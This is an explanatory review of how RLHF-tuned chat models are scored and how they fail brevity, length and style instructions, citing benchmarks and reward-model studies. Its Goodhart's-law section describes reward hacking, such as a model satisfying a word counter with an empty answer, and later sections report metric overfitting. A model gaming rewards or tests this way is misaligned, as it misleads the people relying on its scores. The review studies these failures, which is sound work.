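# Metric overfitting and instruction-following failures in chat models tuned with human feedback

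## How chat models are tuned and how their answers are scored

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, to give answers that people like. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to score well under those predictions. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT and Anthropic used it for Claude, and it did much to turn such models into usable assistants. However, the tuned models' scores on automatic tests can rise while the models still fail to follow a plain request for a short answer or a different style, or follow it with an answer that has no content.

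The prompt "Explain inflation in under 50 words" has two parts. The *request*, "Explain inflation", states the task. The *constraint*, "in under 50 words", limits how the answer may look. Other constraints limit the format, wording or tone.

A model might give three different answers. The first is a clear 120-word explanation with causes and an example, which fulfils the request but exceeds the word limit. The second, "Inflation is when things inflate," keeps to the limit but explains nothing. The third reads, "Inflation is a general rise in prices, so the same money buys less over time. It happens when spending grows faster than the supply of goods, or when costs go up." It explains inflation in 31 words, within the limit, so any sensible scoring scheme should rank it highest. Building a scheme that does so reliably is hard because of how developers train and test these models.

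### From raw text to human comparisons

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a large amount of text. The pretrained model writes fluently but does not yet act as an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may continue it with "What is the capital of Germany?" because a list of questions is plausible text.

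Supervised tuning fixes this. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and continue training the model to predict the next token, scoring only its predictions of the answer's tokens. After this training, the model replies "Paris". The model learns to copy the example answers, but the data doesn't show which of two acceptable answers is better.

Preference data supply that information. Most later work builds on the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the immediate forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. About 40 contractors first helped to assemble example answers for some 13,000 prompts. For another set of 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

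People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. But the preference labels were noisy, since two contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed only about 73% of the time.

### The reward model

People cannot sit inside the training loop and judge millions of answers, so developers train a *reward model* to stand in for them. It is usually a copy of the tuned language model with its output layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward *r*. The standard way to connect these numbers to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

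P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to 73% with a one-point gap and 88% with a two-point gap. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons, which raises the chosen answer's reward and lowers the rejected answer's until the predicted percentages fit people's choices.

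Only differences between rewards matter in this formula. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would change no prediction, so a reward of 3.1 means nothing on its own. A more serious limitation is that the data don't show why a labeller preferred an answer. If a labeller picks the 31-word answer to the inflation prompt over the 120-word one, the word limit may have decided it, or the longer answer may have had a clumsy example. The reward model has to infer which features of the text mattered and combine them all into one number.

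Combining several qualities into a single score can fail even in principle. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that real preferences are sometimes circular because a different attribute decides each comparison. When a prompt sets several constraints, for example, A might beat B for being shorter, B might beat C for being clearer, and C might beat A for being more complete, and no single set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

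Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they had been trained on. They therefore generalised well to new people, but were still wrong about three choices in ten.

### Optimising against the reward

In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, written π, and keep a frozen copy of its starting point, the *reference policy*, written π_ref. The policy answers a prompt *x* with some text *y*, the reward model scores the text, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward minus a penalty:

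E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). For an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, this log ratio is log 10, or about 2.3. With β set to 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 0.23 reward points. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

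The objective has an exact solution, which depends strongly on β. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reward model wrongly rates the 120-word answer one point above the 31-word answer. With β at 0.5, full optimisation multiplies the odds in favour of the long answer by about 7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, which can make the model choose the long answer over the short one almost every time.

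Three algorithms come up again and again in the literature.

**PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, added a clip. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than about 20% in the direction that improves the training objective, further change in that direction brings no more improvement. The clip limits each update, while the KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point overall.

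**GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) removes the value model. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of four answers to the inflation prompt pass a word-limit check and two fail, the passing ones get +1 and the failing ones −1.

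**DPO** (direct preference optimisation) skips the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above so that the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward. Training directly raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with each measured against the reference policy. DPO needs the same comparisons as the method with a reward model, so any quirk in the labels directly affects the policy.

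Training recipes have grown considerably since 2022. Lambert's book describes Tülu 3, an open recipe released by the Allen Institute for AI in late 2024, which used about a million supervised examples and about a million preference pairs. It then added a short stage of reinforcement learning in which programs, rather than a reward model, checked whether the answers were right. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and merging their skills into one final model. Preference tuning is now one stage among many, and a program can replace the reward model for requirements that can be checked definitively, such as a word limit.

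### Three kinds of score

Researchers mostly use three numbers to judge whether tuning worked, and each measures something different in the answers to the inflation prompt.

The *reward-model score* is the average reward of the policy's answers. It is easy to compute because the reward model is already available, and it shows whether the optimisation is working as intended. The reward model receives the prompt as input, so it could in principle give a lower score to an answer that breaks the limit. But it has no word counter, and it responds to "under 50 words" only as far as the comparisons trained it to. A rise in the average doesn't show whether the answers became clearer, followed instructions better, or just got longer.

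The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's. People can make these comparisons, but usually an *AI judge* does, meaning a language model that reads the prompt and both answers and picks one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) reported the win rate alongside the reward-model score. They had 12 simulated annotators, all built on commercial language models, choose between answers to 500 held-out prompts per task, and warned that such judges may themselves favor longer text. An AI judge can take a word limit into account, but it still has to pick one of the two answers. If both models exceed the limit by writing 120 words about inflation, one of them still wins, so a model can have a 70% win rate while breaking the limit every time.

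Code computes the *pass rate* by checking *verifiable constraints*, which are constraints that a short program can test. For example, a program can check "under 50 words" by splitting the answer at the spaces and counting. Constraint satisfaction is the share of constraints, or of prompts, that pass, as in the benchmark IFEval. Unlike the other two scores, this one measures the constraint exactly, but it doesn't measure whether the answer does the requested task. If a prompt asks for an explanation of inflation in under 50 words, "Inflation is when things inflate" passes, and so does a 49-word recipe for lentil soup. A person or another model has to judge *response quality*, which is how well an answer does the requested task apart from any check. Many constraints, such as "sound less formal", also have no short program that tests them.

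Before these automated checks existed, the InstructGPT labellers were already scoring constraints separately in 2022. They gave each answer an overall grade from 1 to 7, then filled in a list of yes-or-no items, including whether the answer missed the task altogether and whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction. The written guidance for the final evaluations also listed "not giving overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful. By these ratings, InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that it made mistakes on prompts with several constraints at once ("list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France") and on summaries with a set number of sentences.

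However, the constraint marks were used to evaluate the models, while the reward model was trained on the rankings. Of its training prompts, 26.3% contained an explicit constraint other than a safety one. For each of these, the labeller had to weigh the constraint against everything else and produce a single ranking, so the reward included no separate signal for following constraints.

### Goodhart's law and two ways to overfit

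Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people or algorithms start optimising for it. Word counts and reward scores track answer quality reasonably well when nobody is optimising for them, but under strong optimisation the easiest way to raise them may have little to do with better answers. Raheja and Pochhi describe this pattern in RLHF: as the policy moves away from its starting point, the learned reward keeps climbing, while the true quality of the answers rises for a while, peaks and then falls. Training past that peak is *overoptimisation*. Raising the reward through behaviour that defeats its purpose, such as answering the inflation prompt with five empty words to satisfy a counter, is usually called *reward hacking*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers reward hacking, overoptimisation and Goodhart's law together as a standard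 part of its RLHF chapter.

The broader term, *metric overfitting*, refers to gains on a score that do not carry over to what the score was meant to measure. It can happen in two quite different ways.

A policy can overfit to a learned reward during a training run without any human decision. The algorithm tries a huge number of answers, and the policy drifts toward those the reward model scores too highly.

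A development team can overfit to a benchmark without training on it, by trying several datasets and learning rates and keeping the model that scores best. Lambert notes that a few thousand supervised examples can noticeably raise a model's scores on chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but that these gains do not always extend to harder abilities.

The InstructGPT experiments were an early warning about relying on tasks that are easy to score. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections that lean towards tasks, such as classification, that automatic metrics handle well. On customer prompts, the FLAN and T0 models won 30% and 27% of comparisons against a baseline with supervised tuning alone, while InstructGPT won 73%. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for.

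Exploiting a reward model and overusing a benchmark are different failures that need different remedies. A KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit its reward model, but it doesn't stop a team from picking the best of forty runs by benchmark score. New human comparisons can expose an exploited reward model, whereas an overused benchmark needs new prompts with constraints that nobody has tuned for. The two failures merge when developers use a benchmark's kind of check as the training reward, because training then directly optimizes the score that was supposed to be an independent test.

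## What happens when a chat model is asked to be brief or to change its style

A chat model can fail by breaking a constraint, as in the 120-word answer to the inflation prompt, or by following the constraint but giving an answer with almost no content. Most benchmarks test only for broken constraints.

### How much models write when a short answer would do

An instruction to be brief has to overcome the length the model writes by default. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured that length with YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts that need only a very short answer. Sixty are empty or too vague to answer (a row of emoji, or just "help"), 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. For each prompt, the team wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear, such as "George Orwell" (13 characters) for "Who wrote 1984?"

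The score on a prompt is the number of extra characters:

excess = max(0, length of the answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

The team took the median excess within each of the three groups of prompts and averaged the three medians. Of the 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023 added the least padding, averaging 22.7 extra characters. GPT-4 averaged 51.2 and the much newer GPT-5.2 averaged 86.8. Asked "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "Jupiter". DeepSeek-V3.2 added a bulleted list covering the planet's diameter, mass, composition and Great Red Spot.

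Newer models were slightly wordier overall, but release date explained only about 4% of the variation (a correlation of 0.21). Wordiness also depended on the kind of prompt. GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, wrote 2 more characters than needed on code and 138.5 more on vague prompts, where it tended to guess at the task when a short clarifying question would have been enough.

YapBench does not check correctness, and most of its prompts do not explicitly ask for brevity. Some people who ask about Jupiter will welcome the extra facts. The results therefore show a tendency toward long answers rather than a failure to follow instructions. This tendency varies enormously between models, and an old, fairly weak model can be less verbose than its successors.

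### Length limits

In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models follow length instructions. They collected 360 question-answering, summary, reasoning and creative writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. They gave each task ten lengths between 16 and 8,192 words (characters for Chinese), and phrased each length three ways, as "exactly", "at most" and "at least". They ran the resulting 10,800 prompts on 26 models.

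The scoring starts from the relative error:

LD = (words written − words requested) / words requested

For exact lengths, an answer that is too short scores 100·e^(5·LD) and one that is too long scores 100·e^(−2·LD). The penalty for extra words is smaller because a user can delete them. If the inflation prompt required exactly 50 words, the good 31-word answer would be 38% too short and score 15, and the 120-word answer would be 140% too long and score 6.

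Models did badly when asked for an exact length. Only three of the 26 reached a score of 60, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 75.4. They did far better with upper limits, where 19 models scored above 90. GPT-4o scored 49.1 for exact lengths and 97.0 for "at most" instructions.

Some of that success was easy to achieve, because half of the ten limits were 512 words or more, and a response can stay under those even if the limit has no effect on it. If GPT-4o scored a perfect 100 on all five long limits, it would still need an average of about 94 on the five short ones to reach 97.0 overall. On the same assumption, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that scored 82.3, averaged only about 65 on the short limits. So the stronger models of early 2025 mostly stayed under a stated limit, or close to it, more reliably than complaints about chatty assistants would suggest, while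 a small model often overshot.

### Several constraints, several turns

Real prompts often contain more than one constraint. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations with four to ten user turns, in which one to three constraints come up at different points, and scores only the final answer. The constraints come from IFBench, a collection that code can check, and many are fiddly, such as putting a keyword at an exact word position. To make sure each task was possible, the team kept it only if a strong model (GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6) met every constraint in at least one of eight tries.

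The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of the 1,245 tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two, and 12.5% with three, so each extra constraint cut the pass rate by about two fifths. The individual constraints did not get harder as their number grew. Models met between 33% and 40% of them throughout, so the pass rate fell because there were more constraints to miss.

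A further 1,471 tasks had looser constraints, such as a tone, a persona or an audience, most of them scored by AI judges. The models met 90.6% of the individual items but still failed between a quarter and a half of the tasks, which had nearly seven items each. Models evidently follow a request for a friendlier tone much more reliably than a request for a particular word in position 17. The scores also depended on the judge's leniency, and swapping one judge for another changed a model's score by 7 points on average.

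In ComplexIF, models met constraints from the opening turn as often as those from the latest one, which does not suggest that they forget constraints over a long conversation. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, has more direct evidence. He gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, and then pushed for changes over several turns ("Make it more novel", "Add one more component"). After each of the first five turns, the model restated the brief in a side copy of the conversation. After Kruthof removed a length cap that was cutting off Gemini's restatements, every model restated the brief accurately in every run under pressure.

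The proposals still strayed from the brief. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of pressured runs that restated the constraints correctly but stretched or broke at least one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. These rates are not very reliable, and Opus classed 91% of its cases as stretched rather than broken. The human ratings are more convincing. People found an outright violation in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

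Kruthof's constraints limit the content of a research plan, such as its budget, rather than its style, and the follow-up messages work against those limits. The test still shows that a model can quote an instruction correctly and break it in the same conversation.

### The em dash

ChatGPT used to be notorious for ignoring users who told it to stop using em dashes, a problem described in Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. In mid-November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that if users put the ban in their custom instructions (standing preferences saved in the settings), "it finally does what it's supposed to do" (Storyboard18, *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users*, 2025). OpenAI also had ChatGPT write a formal apology for "ruining the em dash". According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*,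 the apology contained an em dash, and users replied to Altman with more examples of the chatbot ignoring the ban.

The fix followed the release of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI promoted as better at following instructions. Its announcement used the example "Always respond with six words". GPT-5 agreed in exactly six words. When asked about summer travel, it gave another six-word reply, "How about exploring Japan this summer?", but then added a second sentence. The LessWrong post *GPT-5.1 follows custom instructions and glazes* recounts that GPT-5.1 kept to six words over several replies. Because OpenAI chose the example, it is weak evidence of how often either model fails. It is still a useful illustration, because GPT-5 had already given a complete answer of the right length and didn't stop.

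In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays written under three sets of instructions: no restriction, a ban on markdown (the plain-text code for headings, bold type and lists), and a ban on both markdown and em dashes.

| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
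| No markdown, no em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even when told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 used them more often than human writers did in eight published essays. Its rate was 6.97 in 5,000-word essays, while the human average was 3.23. The samples are small, but the gap between the older and newer models is too wide for sample size to explain. Claude Opus 4.6 is the most interesting case because it used many em dashes by default and none when asked to avoid them. GPT-5.4 used few by default.

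By September 2026, the newest models had nearly stopped using em dashes. The marketing agency Graphite had ten models write articles on 9,974 topics, using a fixed prompt that did not tell them to avoid typical signs of AI writing. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports 0.015 em dashes per 1,000 words for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 2.92 for its predecessor, Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra also used them much less often than human writers. But Graphite found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as human writers, only slightly fewer than the 2,666 for Opus 5.

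One of Graphite's researchers suspects that developers use targeted tests to reduce the best-known signs of AI writing, though the study can't establish that. If he is right, the em dash is a small example of metric overfitting. A model that hardly ever writes an em dash will pass any test that bans them, whether or not it has become better at following style instructions.

### Instructions that go against trained habits

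*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests for habits other than the em dash. The researchers listed the usual features of example answers used in supervised tuning, then wrote eight types of instructions that require the opposite, including code without comments, advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks, and deliberately wrong answers. The benchmark has 1,012 questions in English and Chinese. The team tuned its AI judges until they matched expert-verified scores 98% of the time.

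On English prompts that demanded unusual formatting, GPT-5 scored 72.7, Claude 4 Opus 47.5 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a large open model from Alibaba, 21.7. The Qwen model ranked fifth on IFEval, which uses ordinary checkable constraints, but fell outside the top ten on Inverse IFEval. Its high IFEval rank was a poor predictor of how well it would follow unusual formatting instructions.

Inverse IFEval attributes such results to "cognitive inertia", meaning that the model keeps producing the kind of answer it learned in tuning. That fits the formatting scores, but the same Qwen model scored 85.4 on leaving comments out of code, which also goes against normal practice, so a model can drop some trained habits as soon as it is asked. The benchmark also doesn't include matched versions of its questions with conventional instructions, so a low score may partly reflect a hard question.

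### When the model obeys and the answer shrinks

*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studied how style restrictions affect the content of an answer, which LIFEBench's length scores and ComplexIF's code checks don't measure. The researchers took 40 ordinary prompts, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms", and added one of eight bans at a time. Six bans each covered one thing: commas, colons, semicolons, bullet points or lists, the word "the", or connecting words such as "however". The other two banned commas together with either colons or bullet points. Each open model wrote three answers to every version of every prompt.

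When told not to use commas, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct obeyed almost every time, but its average answer shrank from 685 tokens to 297. The number of distinct content words fell by 41%, and headings, bold type and lists nearly disappeared. A topic such as gradient descent can be explained without commas, so the model could have obeyed and still given a full-length answer.

An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, then rated the free and restricted answers side by side for comprehensiveness. Banning commas lowered the ratings by 27% for the Llama model, 19% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 61% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Averaged over all eight bans, the drops were 23%, 14% and 40%, respectively. They were larger for all three models when GPT-4o, a stronger judge, did the rating. For Llama and Mistral, banning "the" lowered ratings nearly as much as banning commas, even though "the" has nothing to do with formatting.

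GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, did no better when it was tested itself. Under the restriction, its answers fell from an average of 472 words to 216 and became 31% less comprehensive, and the unrestricted answer won 99% of 320 comparisons. Llama's and Qwen's answers shrank again on MT-Bench, a standard set of 80 questions, except for Llama's mathematics answers, which were already short and formulaic.

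All of these ratings come from AI judges, which may favour longer text, and "comprehensive" nearly means "long", so the percentages probably overstate the harm to a reader who likes short answers. However, judge bias can't explain the loss of two fifths of the distinct content words.

A bigger gap in the evidence on brevity is that none of the eight bans limited length. A user who asks for 50 words wants less content, so testing whether models remove too much when asked to be brief would require comparing their answers with good 50-word answers, just as YapBench compares default answers with the shortest sufficient answer.

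The measured loss in quality depended heavily on how answers were judged. When GPT-4o-mini scored each Llama answer on its own, the eight bans appeared to reduce quality by 3.5% on average. In side-by-side comparisons, the loss was 23.4%. The ban on bullets and lists showed no loss when answers were scored separately, but a 12.9% loss when they were compared in pairs. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues explain that each short answer reads well by itself, so a judge that never sees the fuller version doesn't detect what is missing.

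That explanation is plausible, but the two scores measure different things. The separate score combined informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, while the paired score covered only comprehensiveness. A short answer can easily be as clear as a long one, so part of the sevenfold gap must come from the difference in what was scored. Seeing a long answer next to a short one may also exaggerate the contrast. Scoring the same quality under both protocols would show how much each factor contributes.

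### Counting, planning or habit

Poor counting explains some of the broken constraints. In LIFEBench, Zhang and colleagues had models report their word count at the end of an answer. In the examples they plot, models overshot short targets while underestimating their word count, and fell short of long targets while overestimating it. Overestimating would lead a model to stop too early. Poor counting would also help explain the low scores in ComplexIF, where constraints depend on exact positions and ranges.

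Miscounting words can't be the full explanation. A model can leave out an em dash without counting anything, and it can keep well below a limit without an exact count, as most models did. Miscounting also doesn't explain why a comma ban would halve the length of an answer.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues attribute these shortened answers to planning. They argue that the model could write a full answer without commas but plans a minimal one. To test this, they had the model answer freely, then rewrite its answer under the ban. With the ban in the original prompt, Llama kept 49% of its normal length, Mistral 52% and Qwen 13%. With the two-step method, the models kept 96%, 91% and 59%, respectively.

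So Llama and Mistral can write long answers under these bans. The result for Qwen is less clear, because some of its rewrites without commas were four words or fewer. The test used only ten prompts and two bans, and measured length rather than quality. The rewriting step also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which the single-step prompt lacked. Adding that instruction to the single-step prompt would have been an easy and useful control, since it might have recovered some of the length without any rewriting.

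The team also looked for signs of the plan inside the models. They used linear probes, which are simple regressions that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activations. The probes predicted the length of the answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average length. The best probes reached an R² of 0.93 for Qwen, 0.75 for Llama and 0.51 for Mistral, the same order as the severity of the collapse.

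The probe result is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. The 120 prompts mixed unrestricted versions with versions that banned commas or "the", and the restricted answers were much shorter. A probe that detected only whether the prompt contained a ban would therefore predict length quite well. It would also do best on the model whose answers shrank the most, which is the pattern the team found. For Qwen, R² was already 0.77 at the earliest layer they tested. Predicting differences in length among prompts with the *same* ban would be a fairer test.

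The models' outputs point towards habit. Llama's unrestricted answers opened with a bold title, while its restricted ones opened with a plain sentence. Within about ten tokens, its next-word predictions under the two prompts had almost nothing in common. The team thinks tuning taught these models a few templates for a thorough answer, full of headings and lists, and that the models fall back on a short paragraph when a ban rules the template out. On this reading, planning and habit both contribute, and habit determines which plans the model forms easily.

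A model penalized in training for breaking constraints could also learn to write less simply because short answers are less likely to break them. None of these experiments rules out this explanation. If each sentence has a 3% chance of containing a forbidden comma, a ten-sentence answer passes the check 74% of the time and a thirty-sentence answer only 40%.

### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them room to draft and check. On ComplexIF, switching reasoning on raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 22.3% to 37.6% of tasks, and the 9B version's from 16.0% to 28.0%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high. Xu and colleagues note that reasoning lengthened the Qwen models' responses from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. Reasoning also raised the Qwen3 models' overall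 scores on Inverse IFEval.

The results for length are less flattering. The three best models in LIFEBench on exact lengths were all reasoning models, but its results also include six pairs of related models with and without reasoning:

| Length score, without → with reasoning | Exactly | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 → 61.3 | 96.8 → 96.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 → 44.0 | 95.2 → 90.2 |
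| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 48.7 → 50.6 | 99.9 → 97.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 54.3 → 47.7 | 96.7 → 93.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 → 57.8 | 97.2 → 93.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.1 → 57.7 | 95.6 → 89.9 |

When asked for an exact length, four of the six reasoning versions did better than their non-reasoning counterparts (one of them barely) and two did worse. When given an upper limit, the kind of constraint people use when they want a short answer, all six did worse, though mostly by small margins. That consistency is hard to reconcile with a general claim that reasoning makes models better at following instructions.

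These comparisons also mix the effect of reasoning before answering with the effect of being trained to reason. In ComplexIF, the same model answers with reasoning on and off, so the gain comes from the extra thinking and doesn't show how training a model to reason affects its instruction following. Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 comes closer to testing the effect of training, but the results are mixed. R1 did worse than V3 on length in LIFEBench. On Inverse IFEval, a later R1 scored 50.0 overall in English to V3's 39.6, but both scored 29.3 on unusual formatting.

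### Which stage of training is responsible

To find out where the shrinking comes from, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran the same bans on base models, the versions that exist after pretraining and before any tuning as an assistant. With GPT-4o as the judge, the results were:

| | Base: change in comprehensiveness | Base: unrestricted answer wins | Tuned: change in comprehensiveness | Tuned: unrestricted answer wins |
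|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.5% | 55% | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +7.1% | 45% | −48.1% | 99.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −11.2% | 59% | −17.4% | 78.1% |

The gap between base and tuned models is large for Llama and Qwen but much smaller for Mistral, whose base model lost about two thirds as much as the tuned one. Base models also have less to lose, because their unconstrained answers are often unstructured and repetitive. A base model that ignored the ban would also show no collapse, so the comparison depends on how well the base models complied.

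Probes on the Llama and Qwen base models failed, with R² of −4.04 and −0.59, and the team takes this as a sign that tuning creates the internal plan. But they had only 30 samples for this test, and the Qwen base model wrote 156 words on average without a ban and 153 with one, so there was hardly any difference for a probe to find.

The comparison is decent evidence that something after pretraining causes most of the collapse in Llama and Qwen. It can't show that RLHF is the cause, because supervised tuning could also teach the template. A model could learn it by imitating example answers full of headings and lists, or through a reward based on labellers' preference for such answers. Freeburg's explanation of em dashes has the same problem. He attributes their frequency to RLHF but concedes that he uses the term as shorthand for everything after pretraining. In his one before-and-after comparison,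 the Llama base model wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words and the tuned version wrote none, so in that comparison tuning removed them.

The models tested are also a limitation, since the three open ones have seven or eight billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini was long out of date by 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 dropped em dashes on request, but Freeburg didn't measure whether their essays got worse, so quality loss under added constraints still needs to be measured in frontier models. Separating the effects of the two stages of tuning would require applying the same bans to copies of one model saved after pretraining, after supervised tuning and after preference tuning. If the answers already shrink after supervised tuning, the example answers are enough to cause the collapse. If they shrink only after preference tuning, the preference labels and the reward are the more likely causes.

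## How reward models come to favour long and formatted answers

OpenAI (2022) listed excessive wordiness among ChatGPT's known faults when it launched the model. It attributed this to overoptimisation and to the people who compared answers, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". A labeller can see at a glance that one answer covers five points and the other covers two, but checking whether the extra three are correct and useful takes longer.

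People prefer longer answers, but only modestly. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *From Lists to Emojis* that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160 across about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with two models and pick the better answer. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer won 55.7% of the time in a set of human comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering project.

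The preference for long answers is partly justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people usually rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a short, vague one, and that some prompts explicitly ask for detail. An unbiased reward model might therefore still give longer answers higher rewards on average, so zero correlation between length and reward may be the wrong target.

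For the prompt "Explain inflation", a 120-word answer with causes and an example is arguably better than a 31-word one. If the prompt adds "in under 50 words", the shorter answer should rank higher. A reward model that learned to favour length from prompts without a limit will still score the longer answer higher.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether people like the extra length itself or the content that usually comes with it. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote each exaggerated answer to undo the change, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

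Across the five features, people mildly disliked the exaggerated feature, with an average correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices, compared with +0.36 for reward models. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. The labellers' taste therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something in the training of reward models turns a weak or mixed preference into a strong one.

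### A label without a reason

A preference label records which answer a labeller chose but not why, so the training loss doesn't depend on whether the reward model favours that answer for a good reason. If a labeller picks a 120-word explanation of inflation because it includes an example, the loss falls by the same amount whether the reward model scores the explanation higher for the example, the length or a bold heading.

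Over many comparisons, training favours features that are easy to compute and predict the preferred answer more often than not. Length meets both conditions, and almost every pair of answers differs in it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call such traits "survivor features", because these simple surface traits remain when training reduces many human criteria to one number and loses the subtler ones.

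Bharadwaj and colleagues found signs of this in the Skywork collection, the preference data behind the reward models they tested. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. This preference is tiny, and the answers with jargon may also have had better content. But on the controlled pairs, the reward models favoured jargon far more often than people did.

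By contrast, the reward models' preference for lists mostly reproduced human preference, at least for short questions that set no format. When only one answer in the sample had list structure, it won 65.5% of the time. On the controlled pairs, the models scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Favouring lists becomes an error when the user has asked for plain prose.

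Constraints are at a disadvantage in this kind of training because they rarely decide a comparison. About a quarter of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model contained an explicit constraint. For those prompts, the constraint separates two answers only if one meets it and the other doesn't. If each answer has a three-in-four chance of meeting it, that happens in 37.5% of pairs. On those assumptions, a constraint could decide about one comparison in ten, and these comparisons would be spread over word limits, formats, tones and banned words.

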